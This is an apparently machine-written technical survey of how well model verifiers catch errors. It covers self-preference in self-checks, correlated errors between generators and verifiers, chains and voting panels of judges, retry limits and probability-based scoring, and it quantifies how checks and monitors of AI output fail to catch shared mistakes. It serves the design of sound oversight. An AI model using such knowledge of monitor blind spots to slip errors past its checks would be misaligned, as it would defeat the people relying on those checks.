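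A test on medical images comes closer to an accept-or-escalate decision, because each verifier judges one answer at a time. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models answer questions about scans and other medical images, then check answers in a fresh conversation. When the models checked their own work, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. Every model also judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model had written them. A statistical model separated the effects of how lenient the verifier is, how convincing the generator's errors are, and whether the two are the same model. All six favoured their own errors, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for comparable errors by other models. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' comparable errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

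Hiding the answer from the verifier didn't solve this. When Jin and colleagues had the models re-solve questions they had got wrong, without showing them their earlier answers, 79.0% of the new answers repeated or were compatible with the original mistake. A model that misreads a scan once will probably misread it again. The rate was much lower in the mathematics results in the previous section, where an 8B model re-solving MATH-500 problems matched only 9.0% of the wrong answers, although those answers came from different fine-tuned versions of one model.

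Jin and colleagues had the model produce a rival answer and find a visible detail that would tell the two answers apart. The model then looked for that detail in a fresh conversation, without seeing either answer, and its report determined whether the original answer was kept. This lowered *f* by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best answer-hiding method they tested.

### Errors a model corrects only in other people's text

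A model may also fail to correct an error in its own reply that it would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error in one or the other. One model ended its turn right after the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when the claim was already in its reply, but explained that the answer is 2 when the claim came from the user.

The blind spot is the proportion by which a model's correction rate falls when the error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 20% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75%. Tsui tested 14 open models on about 2,000 items, from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. None of the models produces extended reasoning before answering, and their average blind spot was 64.5%.

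Training data seems to be the main cause of the blind spot. Typical instruction data contains almost no examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while data written by reasoning models contains many. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the 14 models' average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot, so the problem mainly affects systems that run models with reasoning switched off.

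A gate normally gives the verifier the answer in a new conversation, as text to be judged. This already avoids the blind spot, so the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often a model would accept its own wrong answers in a gate. But the verifier can still miss the mistake. When Tsui showed models errors they had made naturally, presented as somebody else's text, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A new conversation is still worth using, but it leaves most of a model's real mistakes uncorrected.

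### The false-agreement formula

Suppose two models judge the same set of false claims. The first wrongly accepts a share *p*₁ of them, and the second a share *p*₂. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far their mistakes fall on the same claims. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the models accept exactly the same false claims. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) call the share of false claims that both models accept false agreement, and calculate it as follows:

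false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If both models accept 20% of false claims, the first term is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Each square root is 0.4, so the second term is ρ × 0.4 × 0.4, or ρ × 16%.

| Error correlation | False claims that both accept | Share of one model's errors that the other repeats |
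|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 20% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 49% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 100% |

The last column is the closest to a gate's *f*. When the correlation is 0.36, a verifier that accepts 20% of false claims overall accepts 49% of the ones that fooled the other model. Someone who tested the verifier on a general set of false claims would expect an *f* of 20% and get more than twice that.

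False agreement requires both models to be wrong, so it can't happen more often than the more accurate model makes errors, but it can be much rarer. If the models are wrong on 10% and 5% of false claims, they are both wrong on 0.5% when their errors are unrelated, and on 5% when the more accurate model is wrong only where the other is too.

The formula can also compare the effect of a more accurate verifier with that of one whose errors are less correlated with the generator's. If the two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving the verifier's error rate to 10% reduces it to 6.3%. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors, so the correlation might rise.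 But it would have to reach 0.65, close to the highest value possible with these error rates, to cancel the benefit.

### Shared errors that show up without labels

Calculating *p*₁, *p*₂ and ρ requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also describe the consistency floor, a measure that doesn't require this. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, so if two models each accept both, they have made a mistake on the same pair. The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which this happens.

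This figure is called a floor because the rate of false agreement is at least that high and may be higher. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs, each with one true claim and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. False agreement is then 10%. In six of those ten pairs, both models also accept the true claim, and only these six count toward the floor, which is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, and without labels its consistent verdicts look the same as correct ones.

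The share of false agreement that the floor captures depends on how the models tend to fail. With the models' ordinary yes/no outputs, it captured 71% to 98%, depending on the dataset, but much of that came from their tendency to say yes to everything. Adjusting for this tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%. A verifier trained to give consistent answers will rarely accept both claims, so its floor can be close to zero even if it shares many errors with the generator. No other statistic from unlabelled verdicts can raise the floor without assumptions about which claims are true.

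A high floor is therefore good evidence of a problem, but a low one proves very little. The method suits yes/no answers and simple comparisons, which have a clear opposite. The two claims in a pair must not both be true, because correct verdicts would then look like a shared error.

### Does a verifier from another family help?

A large experiment supports using a verifier from a different model family than the generator. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, factual knowledge and common sense. The models solved the problems, then judged their own solutions, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families.

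Lu and colleagues compared these pairings by verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In the worked example in the first section, the gain is 6.6 percentage points (96.6% − 90%) when 90% of all answers are correct. The same verifier has a gain of 22.6 points when 60% are correct, because there are more wrong answers to remove. The gain is the expected improvement in accuracy from drawing new answers until the verifier accepts one. The researchers tested this on 144 pairings of 12 models, with up to ten attempts per problem, and the predicted gains tracked the actual improvements well.

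Verifiers from other families gave the largest gains on average, and models checking their own solutions gave the smallest. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own and their family's wrong answers, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking their own solutions. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

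Both within and across model families, the more closely two models' solutions resembled each other, the more of the generator's wrong answers the verifier accepted. Gains from verification were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic, where a verifier can check an answer without repeating all the work, than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

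Gorbett and colleagues reached a much less encouraging conclusion about model families. They had 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge fixed true and false claims from five datasets. To compare families, they trained probes instead of using the models' written verdicts. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe uses logistic regression.

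| | Mass-mean probes | Logistic probes |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, same family | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Error correlation, different families | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, same family | 9.8% | 8.4% |
| False agreement, different families | 8.9% | 8.9% |

With both kinds of probe, errors were less correlated in mixed pairs, where the two models came from different families, than in same-family pairs. False agreement hardly differed, though, and with logistic probes it was slightly higher in mixed pairs. Two of the five families had only one model each, and these two less accurate than average models could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixed pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs, and the difference with mass-mean probes was still about one percentage point. False agreement varied far more between individual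 pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so whether two models shared a family did little to predict the rate for that pair.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because their models judged different things. Lu and colleagues' verifiers read a solution with its reasoning, and familiar reasoning could sway them. Gorbett and colleagues' models each judged a short claim that neither had written, so they saw no generator's reasoning. Only Lu and colleagues' experiment could therefore reveal whether verifiers are lenient towards arguments like their own. Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output.

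The same change can also look larger or smaller depending on the measure. Suppose a generator is wrong on 20% of questions, and a verifier with *t* = 95% accepts 49% of the wrong answers. Its gain is 8.6 percentage points. If a verifier from another family accepts only 41% of the wrong answers, the gain rises by a fifth, to 10.3 points, but the number of wrong answers accepted per 100 questions falls only from 9.8 to 8.2. A researcher could correctly report either that the new family clearly improves verification or that most of the shared errors remain.

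Lu and colleagues' comparison also mixes the effect of model family with that of generator strength, because it averages over the generators in each group. When a strong model checks its own solutions, the errors are subtle, but many solutions from other families come from weaker models, whose errors are more numerous and easier to spot. The strong model's gain would therefore be higher for other families even if it had no bias towards its own. The link between similar solutions and accepted errors may have the same weakness, since models of similar strength probably write similar solutions.

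Jin and colleagues' experiment doesn't have this problem, because they adjusted for how convincing each generator's errors were and still found that every model favoured its own. The case against self-verification is therefore strong, but there is weaker support for preferring a verifier from any other family over a different model from the same family.

### A second reviewer for code and documents

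Most of these experiments use questions with short answers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) covers longer work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Song ran 900 review sessions, some with the same Claude model and others with GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

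A Claude review in a fresh session and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%). Both results were among the best for their kind of pair, but even the weakest mixed pair found 44.7%, more than any pair of Claude reviews.

The advantage could come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Using a different model also didn't help when that model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reviews scored below Claude's own fresh reviews on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms.

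Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. In the pairing that found 85 errors in total, one review found 56, the other found 64, and both missed another 65. If their misses had been unrelated, they would both have missed about 54. Applying the false-agreement formula to missed errors gives a correlation of about 0.31, close to the values that Gorbett and colleagues measured.

Claude's fresh reviews scored highest on code, while the other companies' models did better on the tutorials. Song's scoring may have put Claude at a disadvantage. Software matched each review to the planted errors partly by shared words. The material was in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first round were in English, so the software may have missed some correct findings. Claude had inserted the errors on instruction, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes unknowingly, which are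 the ones a gate has to catch.

### Picking a verifier for a particular generator

The generator shouldn't be the only check on its own answers, even in a fresh conversation. The choice among other models should depend first on accuracy at the task. If two candidates are equally accurate, it is sensible to prefer one from a different family than the generator. Neither accuracy nor a different family guarantees a low *f*, so each candidate should judge a sample of the generator's wrong answers, as Han recommends.

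Other models' mistakes can still help show why a verifier fails. Suppose a candidate verifier accepts 50% of the generator's wrong answers, but only 20% of the wrong answers an equally capable model gives to similarly difficult questions. The gap suggests that the candidate shares the generator's mistakes, and another verifier of the same accuracy might do better. If the candidate accepts about 50% of both, it probably lacks the skill to judge these questions, and switching to an equally skilled model is unlikely to help. The system then needs a more capable verifier or a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment of the right answer, such as running a test or looking up a source.

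## What is gained by adding more checks

If one check accepts too many wrong answers, a system can add more checks. A chain accepts an answer only if every check accepts it, while a panel decides by majority vote. In both designs, an extra check usually helps less than it would if the checks made errors independently, because a wrong answer that gets past one check is more likely than average to get past another.

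### Chains of independent checks

If the checks make their mistakes independently, every check in the chain multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *t*/*f*, so after *k* acceptances:

odds of being correct = odds before × (*t*/*f*)ᵏ

Suppose half of the generator's answers are correct, and each check accepts all the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The odds that an answer is correct start at 1 to 1, and each check it passes multiplies them by 1/0.3, or about 3.3. After five checks the odds are about 410 to 1, so 99.8% of accepted answers are correct. After ten checks, fewer than one accepted answer in 100,000 is wrong.

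### Chains whose checks share mistakes

Han drops the assumption of independence and gives each wrong answer its own chance of passing the verifier's check. Suppose half of the wrong answers pass a check 10% of the time and the other half pass 50% of the time. A single check accepts 30% of the wrong answers on average, and five sixths of those come from the half that passes more often. A second check therefore accepts 43% of the wrong answers that passed the first. Overall, 13% of wrong answers pass both checks, compared with 9% if the checks were independent. This is a survivorship effect, since errors that pass early checks are more likely than average to pass later ones.

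In Han's main example, the chances vary continuously between 0 and 1, following a beta distribution with a mean of 30%. The correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer is 0.3. The false-agreement formula from the previous section then gives the share of wrong answers that pass two checks: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.21, or 15.3%. For longer chains, the beta distribution has two parameters, here *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 1.63, and the share of remaining wrong answers that each new check accepts is:

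(*a* + *j*) / (*a* + *b* + *j*), where *j* is the number of checks already passed

The first check accepts 30% (0.7/2.33), the second 51% (1.7/3.33), and the third 62% (2.7/4.33). The table applies these shares to 10,000 answers, half of them correct.

| Checks passed | Wrong answers left, independent | Wrong answers left, Han's model | Accepted answers correct, independent | Accepted answers correct, Han's model |
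|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 450 | 765 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 135 | 477 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 12 | 245 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | fewer than 1 | 91 | 99.999% | 98.2% |

After five checks, 4.7% of accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the share expected if the checks' mistakes were independent. Another five checks of the same kind reduce the number of accepted wrong answers from 245 to 91. One check with the same *f*, but with mistakes unrelated to those of the others, would reduce it to about 74. A different kind of check can therefore remove more wrong answers than several more calls to the same verifier.

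### Errors that every check misses

Some wrong answers may fool the verifier every time, for example because the verifier has learned the same false fact as the generator. No number of repeated checks will remove them. If *p* is the share of answers that are correct and *c* is the share of wrong answers that always pass, then even an endless chain that never rejects a correct answer has a ceiling:

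highest share of accepted answers that are correct = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*c*]

If half of the answers are correct and 10% of the wrong ones always pass, adding more checks cannot raise the share of accepted answers that are correct above 90.9%. If 90% of the answers are correct, the limit is 98.9%.

### When another check does harm

Real verifiers also reject some correct answers, and they have more chances to do so in a longer chain of checks. In Han's second example, a check accepts 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, and both probabilities vary from answer to answer. If the checks were independent, 98.2% of accepted answers would be correct after five checks, and the share would keep rising with more. In Han's model, the share peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty.

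The decline starts because the sixth check accepts 77.7% of the wrong answers that reach it, but only 76.5% of the correct ones. About 18% of correct answers pass five checks of this kind, and only about 1% pass twenty. A gate would escalate the rest needlessly, and with more than five checks the answers it accepted would also be less reliable. An extra check makes accepted answers more reliable only if, among answers that have passed every earlier check, it accepts a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones. Its average *t* and *f* on all answers don't show whether it does.

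### How well tested the chain model is

Han's results are theoretical and have been validated only on synthetic data. In a simulation of 4,000 wrong answers with a true correlation of 0.30, two verdicts per answer were enough to estimate the correlation at 0.27. With eight verdicts per answer, the fitted model predicted that 95.4% of answers accepted after five checks would be correct, and the true figure was 95.3%. But Han generated the data from the model's assumptions, so the simulation shows that the estimation method works under those assumptions and doesn't test whether real verifiers meet them.

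The ceiling is much harder to estimate than the correlation. Han simulated one case in which 10% of wrong answers always passed and another in which the same 10% passed 97% of the time. The ceiling is 91% in the first case and 100% in the second, but the two cases looked almost the same with five verdicts per answer. It took about 50 verdicts per answer to tell them apart.

Real verdicts cluster as the model assumes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems. The judges accepted wrong answers 51% of the time on average. If their mistakes had been unrelated, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, but a third were.

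### Panels that vote

A majority vote can raise *f* as well as lower it, because it accepts fewer of the errors that most judges catch but more of the errors that most judges miss. If each of nine judges has a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer, and their votes are otherwise independent, the majority accepts it 27% of the time. If each judge has a 60% chance of accepting it, the majority does so 73% of the time.

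Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls. On MATH-500, the majority accepted slightly more of the correct answers (*t* rose from 93.1% to 95.5%) but also more of the wrong ones (*f* rose from 50.7% to 53.4%), so *t*/*f* fell slightly and the extra calls did not help. On GPQA's science questions, *f* fell by a quarter and *t* rose by 7%. When the system could choose among 64 candidate answers per question, using nine calls instead of one raised the share of questions it answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

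A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss from correlated mistakes as a number of effective votes. If *n* judges' errors all have the same variance *v*, and each pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is *v*[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*. The average of *m* independent votes has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives:

effective votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With no correlation, this equals *n*. With a correlation above zero, it can never exceed 1/ρ, however many judges join the panel.

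*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority label of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. The first five judges supplied 1.96 of these on average, and adding any number of judges with the same correlation would not raise the total above about 2.6.

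The panel of judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best judge alone was right on 71.8%. A simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent votes reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although a developer would need labelled data to identify that judge. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

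Unanimity was also weaker evidence than it would have been if the judges had voted independently. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs, but they disagreed with the human majority on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent votes would have produced an error rate of about 0.02%. Some of the 29 may not be real mistakes, because many of the pairs were ambiguous. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. On those clearer pairs, the panel was equivalent to 2.67 independent votes, so ambiguity explains only a little of the overlap in the judges' errors.

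### A jury that solves the problem

*LLMs as a Jury* reports a more favourable result for a panel of models that re-solve each problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. The same model and three from other companies (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The system returned the candidate whose answer had the most support from the four.

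| Method of choosing among the 12 candidates | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 95.2% | 33.3% |
| Process reward model, 7B | 92.8% | 29.3% |
| Process reward model, 72B | 94.6% | 32.3% |
| Outcome reward model, 72B | 95.6% | 30.3% |
| Jury of four models | 96.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 53.0% |

On MATH-500, the jury clearly beat both process reward models, but its lead over the outcome reward model could be due to chance. Its lead over the larger process reward model on GPQA could also be due to chance. The jury needed four full solutions per problem, whereas reward models generate no text.

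A gate could accept an answer only when all four models agree. On MATH-500, they agreed on 85% of the problems and were right on 99.5% of those. On GPQA, 76.9% of their unanimous answers were correct. Six unanimous answers were marked wrong, which implies that the models agreed on only about 26 of the 198 problems.

Two of the six were correct answers in a format that the grading software didn't recognise. The other four were genuine:

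- In a chemistry problem, all four models gave an enthalpy of formation of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the reference answer was the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kilojoules.
- All four attributed an absorption line from a distant source to the well-known 21-centimetre hydrogen line and answered accordingly. The reference answer was the cold atomic gas between the stars.
- In a problem about a particle accelerator, all four counted 2,500 revolutions. The reference answer was 3,536, which is larger by a factor of √2.
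- All four identified the right fluorinated compound but left out the details of its three-dimensional arrangement that the reference answer included.

The models had all followed the same convention or made the same modelling assumption. A gate that relied on unanimity would have accepted only about 26 of the 198 answers, and four of those, about 15%, would have been wrong.

### How both results can hold

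The jury's models made errors that were about as correlated as those of Kohli's judges. Their average error correlation was 0.47, so by the same formula the four models were equivalent to only about 1.7 independent votes. But that correlation measures only whether two models are both wrong, and a jury's result also depends on whether they give the same wrong answer. Kohli's judges had three labels to choose from, so two judges who were both wrong often picked the same one. A math problem has countless possible wrong answers, so models that are wrong can split their votes. If two of the four models find the correct answer and the other two make different mistakes, the correct answer wins with only half of the votes.

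*LLMs as a Jury* calculates the rate of unanimous errors by multiplying the chance that every model is wrong by the chance that they all then give the same wrong answer. The measured rate was 0.4% of problems on MATH-500 but 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. A panel that votes only "correct" or "incorrect" on an answer lacks the protection of models making different mistakes, because every judge who wrongly accepts the answer casts the same vote.

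Kohli compared a panel of judges with the best single judge and with an ideal panel of independent judges, whereas *LLMs as a Jury* compared its jury with reward models and with repeated attempts by one generator. *LLMs as a Jury* acknowledges that voting does not beat the strongest member when the members differ widely in ability.

A panel with few effective votes can still be accurate. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models, each with three different prompts, judged whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". The 21 judges had an error correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes. An expert who audited some of their verdicts overturned none of 100 unanimous ones and 12 of 300 on which the judges had split. Most judges were accurate on this task because the description usually settles the question. The audit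 covered only verdicts that matched a label already attached to the product, so they had extra support. Finding no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts is also compatible with an error rate of up to 3.6%.

Scarinci and colleagues also found that varying the model helped more than varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each were 91.8% accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

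### Giving some judges more weight

If two judges usually make the same mistakes, a panel could count them for less than two full votes. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested this with three judges. Before scaling so that the weights sum to one, each judge's weight was:

*q*^κ × exp(−η₁*R* − η₂*T*)

Here *q* is the judge's accuracy, *R* measures how much its errors overlap with those of the other judges, and *T* measures how much they overlap with the generator's errors. The researchers set κ, η₁ and η₂, which control the strength of each adjustment, using separate labelled questions.

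| Weighting | Verdicts correct | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 84.7% | 13.0% |
| By accuracy | 88.1% | 10.9% |
| By accuracy and overlap | 88.2% | 10.4% |

Almost all of the improvement came from giving the more accurate judges more weight. A panel of three may have too little redundancy for the overlap terms to remove, but even in Kohli's results with nine judges, weights based on error correlation closed only about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset and did worse than equal votes on another. Weighting can't recover information that none of the judges has, so a developer should usually begin with accuracy weights and add an overlap term only if it lowers the error on new labelled answers.

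### Regenerating until an answer passes

A system can also keep one verifier and have the generator try again whenever the verifier rejects its answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that accuracy then has a limit set by the verifier's false acceptances, regardless of how many attempts the system can afford. For questions of equal difficulty, Iyengar gives the chance of returning a correct answer within *N* attempts as:

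precision × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *s* is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. The first section's example has a generator that is right 60% of the time and a verifier with *t* = 95% and *f* = 30%, so *s* is 69% and precision is 82.6%. The chance of returning a correct answer is 57.0% with one attempt, 74.7% with two, 80.1% with three and 82.4% with five, and it can never exceed 82.6%. Extra attempts raise coverage, but 17.4% of accepted answers are still wrong.

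Han suggests that when a system can retry, rejecting correct answers only adds time. But by Iyengar's formula, it also lowers precision, which depends on the share of correct answers accepted (*t*) as well as the share of wrong answers accepted (*f*). If half of the answers are correct and *f* is 30%, lowering *t* from 100% to 67% lowers precision from 76.9% to 69.0%, with or without retries.

When questions differ in difficulty, retrying also raises the error rate among accepted answers. Suppose the same verifier checks answers to 5,000 easy questions, which the generator gets right 90% of the time, and 5,000 hard ones, which it gets right 10% of the time. Among answers accepted on the first attempt, 24% are wrong. Most of the easy questions then have an accepted answer, so the retries are mostly on hard ones, and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 52% on the second attempt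 and 69% on the third. If the system retries until every question has an accepted answer, 39% of all the answers it returns are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues observed the same pattern in short programming tasks. They used each task's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger set to check whether passing programs were correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. If the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts.

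They also found that, among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar found that *f* on these tasks was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true, because a weak model makes so many mistakes that the few that pass can still outnumber its correct programs. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers, then no number of retries will make the weak model as accurate as the strong one.

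A retry loop should therefore allow only a few attempts before the system escalates the question. The developer should choose the limit by measuring the error rate separately for answers accepted on the first, second and later attempts, because a single average would not show how quickly the error rate rises.

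## Which signals a running system can see

When deciding whether to accept an answer, the system has the verifier's output, perhaps some probabilities from the generator, and the results of any tests. Other evidence, such as a user's complaint, arrives only after someone has used the answer. No one knows whether an accepted answer was correct unless someone runs a strong check.

### Signals at the moment of decision

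| Signal | How to compute it | Extra cost | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Read "correct" or "incorrect" from the verifier's reply | One verifier call | A doubtful pass looks the same as a clear one |
| Stated score | Ask the verifier for a number, such as 0 to 100 | A few tokens | Scores bunch on a few values and shift with the prompt's wording |
| Probability of the verdict token | Read the probability the verifier assigned to the word "correct" | None, if the provider returns it | It can be close to 1 for a wrong verdict |
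| Spread over repeated verdicts | Run the verifier several times and take the share of passes, or the standard deviation of the scores | One call per repeat | Every repeat can miss the same error |
| Agreement among the generator's samples | Have the generator answer several times and count matching answers | One generation per sample, plus the comparison | The generator can repeat one mistake |
| Disagreement between models | Compare a second model's answer, or measure how unlikely that model finds the first answer | Between one reading pass and one full generation | It is low when both models make the same mistake |
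| Tool and test results | Run the code, search or citation check and record the result | Usually little compute, but someone has to write the test | A test misses whatever it doesn't cover, and a tool crash can look like a wrong answer |
| Missing evidence | Let the verifier reply "not enough evidence", or have software check that the needed documents arrived | A few tokens | The verifier may guess instead |
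| Failed or unreadable verifier calls | Count timeouts, refusals, cut-off replies and malformed output | The failed call and any retries | Leaving them out of the statistics can hide the hardest questions |

One reply can supply several of these signals. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a content-moderation system in which a model decides whether a text or video breaks a rule. The model replies with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive, and 3 if the rule itself doesn't settle the case. If it assigns a probability of 55% to "yes" and 40% to "no", the verdict is "yes", the top probability is 0.55, and the margin over the runner-up is 0.15. If another item gets 97% and 2%, the verdict is also "yes", but the margin is 0.95. These numbers describe the moderating model's own decision, but the same calculation works on a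 verifier's verdict.

Bachar and colleagues also asked for a stated confidence from 0 to 100. Earlier studies had found such scores poorly calibrated, but leaving them out raised the system's costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so they carried some information that the token probabilities lacked.

Letting the model reason before it answered raised its confidence without improving its calibration. This may be because, once a model has written several sentences explaining why an answer is correct, "correct" is the likely next word even if the argument is bad.

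The two "inconclusive" digits indicate both that a case is hard and why. The researchers propose sending cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and revising the guidelines when cases reveal unclear rules. In a verifier gate, missing evidence might mean that a search returned nothing or that a cited document failed to load. Asking a stronger model to judge the same incomplete material would then waste money.

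The gate needs a rule for verifier calls that fail to return a usable verdict. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, a model can reach its token limit while still reasoning and return no visible text, although the customer still pays for the tokens. The guide recommends initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Bachar and colleagues retried malformed replies up to three times. If the retries also fail, the gate should escalate, because a missing verdict is not evidence for or against the answer. Hard questions tend to need more reasoning, so they probably hit the limit more often, and a report that covers only completed calls would make the verifier look better than it is.

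### Turning token probabilities into a continuous score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then chooses one. A verifier that prints "5" on a five-point scale may have given 5 a probability of 95% or 40%, and the printed number doesn't show which. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score from the probabilities instead.

Their verifier reads a task and the records of two attempts at it by AI agents, then scores each attempt. Suppose the verifier gives these probabilities on a five-point scale:

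| Score | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 55% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% |
| **Most likely score** | **5** | **5** |
| **Expected score** | **4.65** | **4.40** |

An ordinary judge gives both attempts a 5. The expected score multiplies each level by its probability and adds the results, so A's is 5 × 0.70 + 4 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.05, or 4.65. This separates the two attempts because it reflects that the verifier is less certain about B. A pass/fail verdict also hides differences in certainty, since it passes an answer with a 95% probability of "correct" as well as one with 55%.

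The full method uses 20 levels, and letters stand for the levels so that software can read the probability of each one. It also repeats the evaluation and splits the question into separate criteria. For coding agents, there are three criteria: whether the attempt meets the task's requirements, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. With *C* criteria, *K* repeats and *G* levels, the score is:

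score = (1/*CK*) × Σ over criteria, repeats and levels of [probability of the level × value of the level]

The last step rescales the score to lie between 0 and 1. On the five-point example, A gets 0.91 and B gets 0.85. To rank attempts, Kwok and colleagues use a logistic function to turn the difference between two scores into a preference between 0 and 1. Because two scores can differ by at most 1, the preference can't exceed about 0.73, even when one attempt gets the top score and the other gets the bottom one. The preference is useful for ranking, but it isn't the probability that an attempt is correct.

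### What the continuous score improved

Kwok and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier and measured how often it scored a successful attempt higher than a failed attempt at the same task. This rate rose from 73.1% to 77.5% when they increased the number of score tokens from one to 20. It rose from 74.7% to 77.5% when they increased the number of evaluations from one to 16, and most of that gain came from the first few repeats. Using a single criterion gave rates between 75.2% and 76.4%, and using all three together gave 78.3%.

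An ordinary judge gave tied scores in 26.7% of comparisons with one evaluation and 5.5% with 16. The continuous score produced no ties. In one case, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the results. The other agent gave up waiting and tested against an altered copy of the database. The researchers had the verifier compare the two attempts 100 times:

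| Scoring method | Correct attempt higher | Tie | Wrong attempt higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

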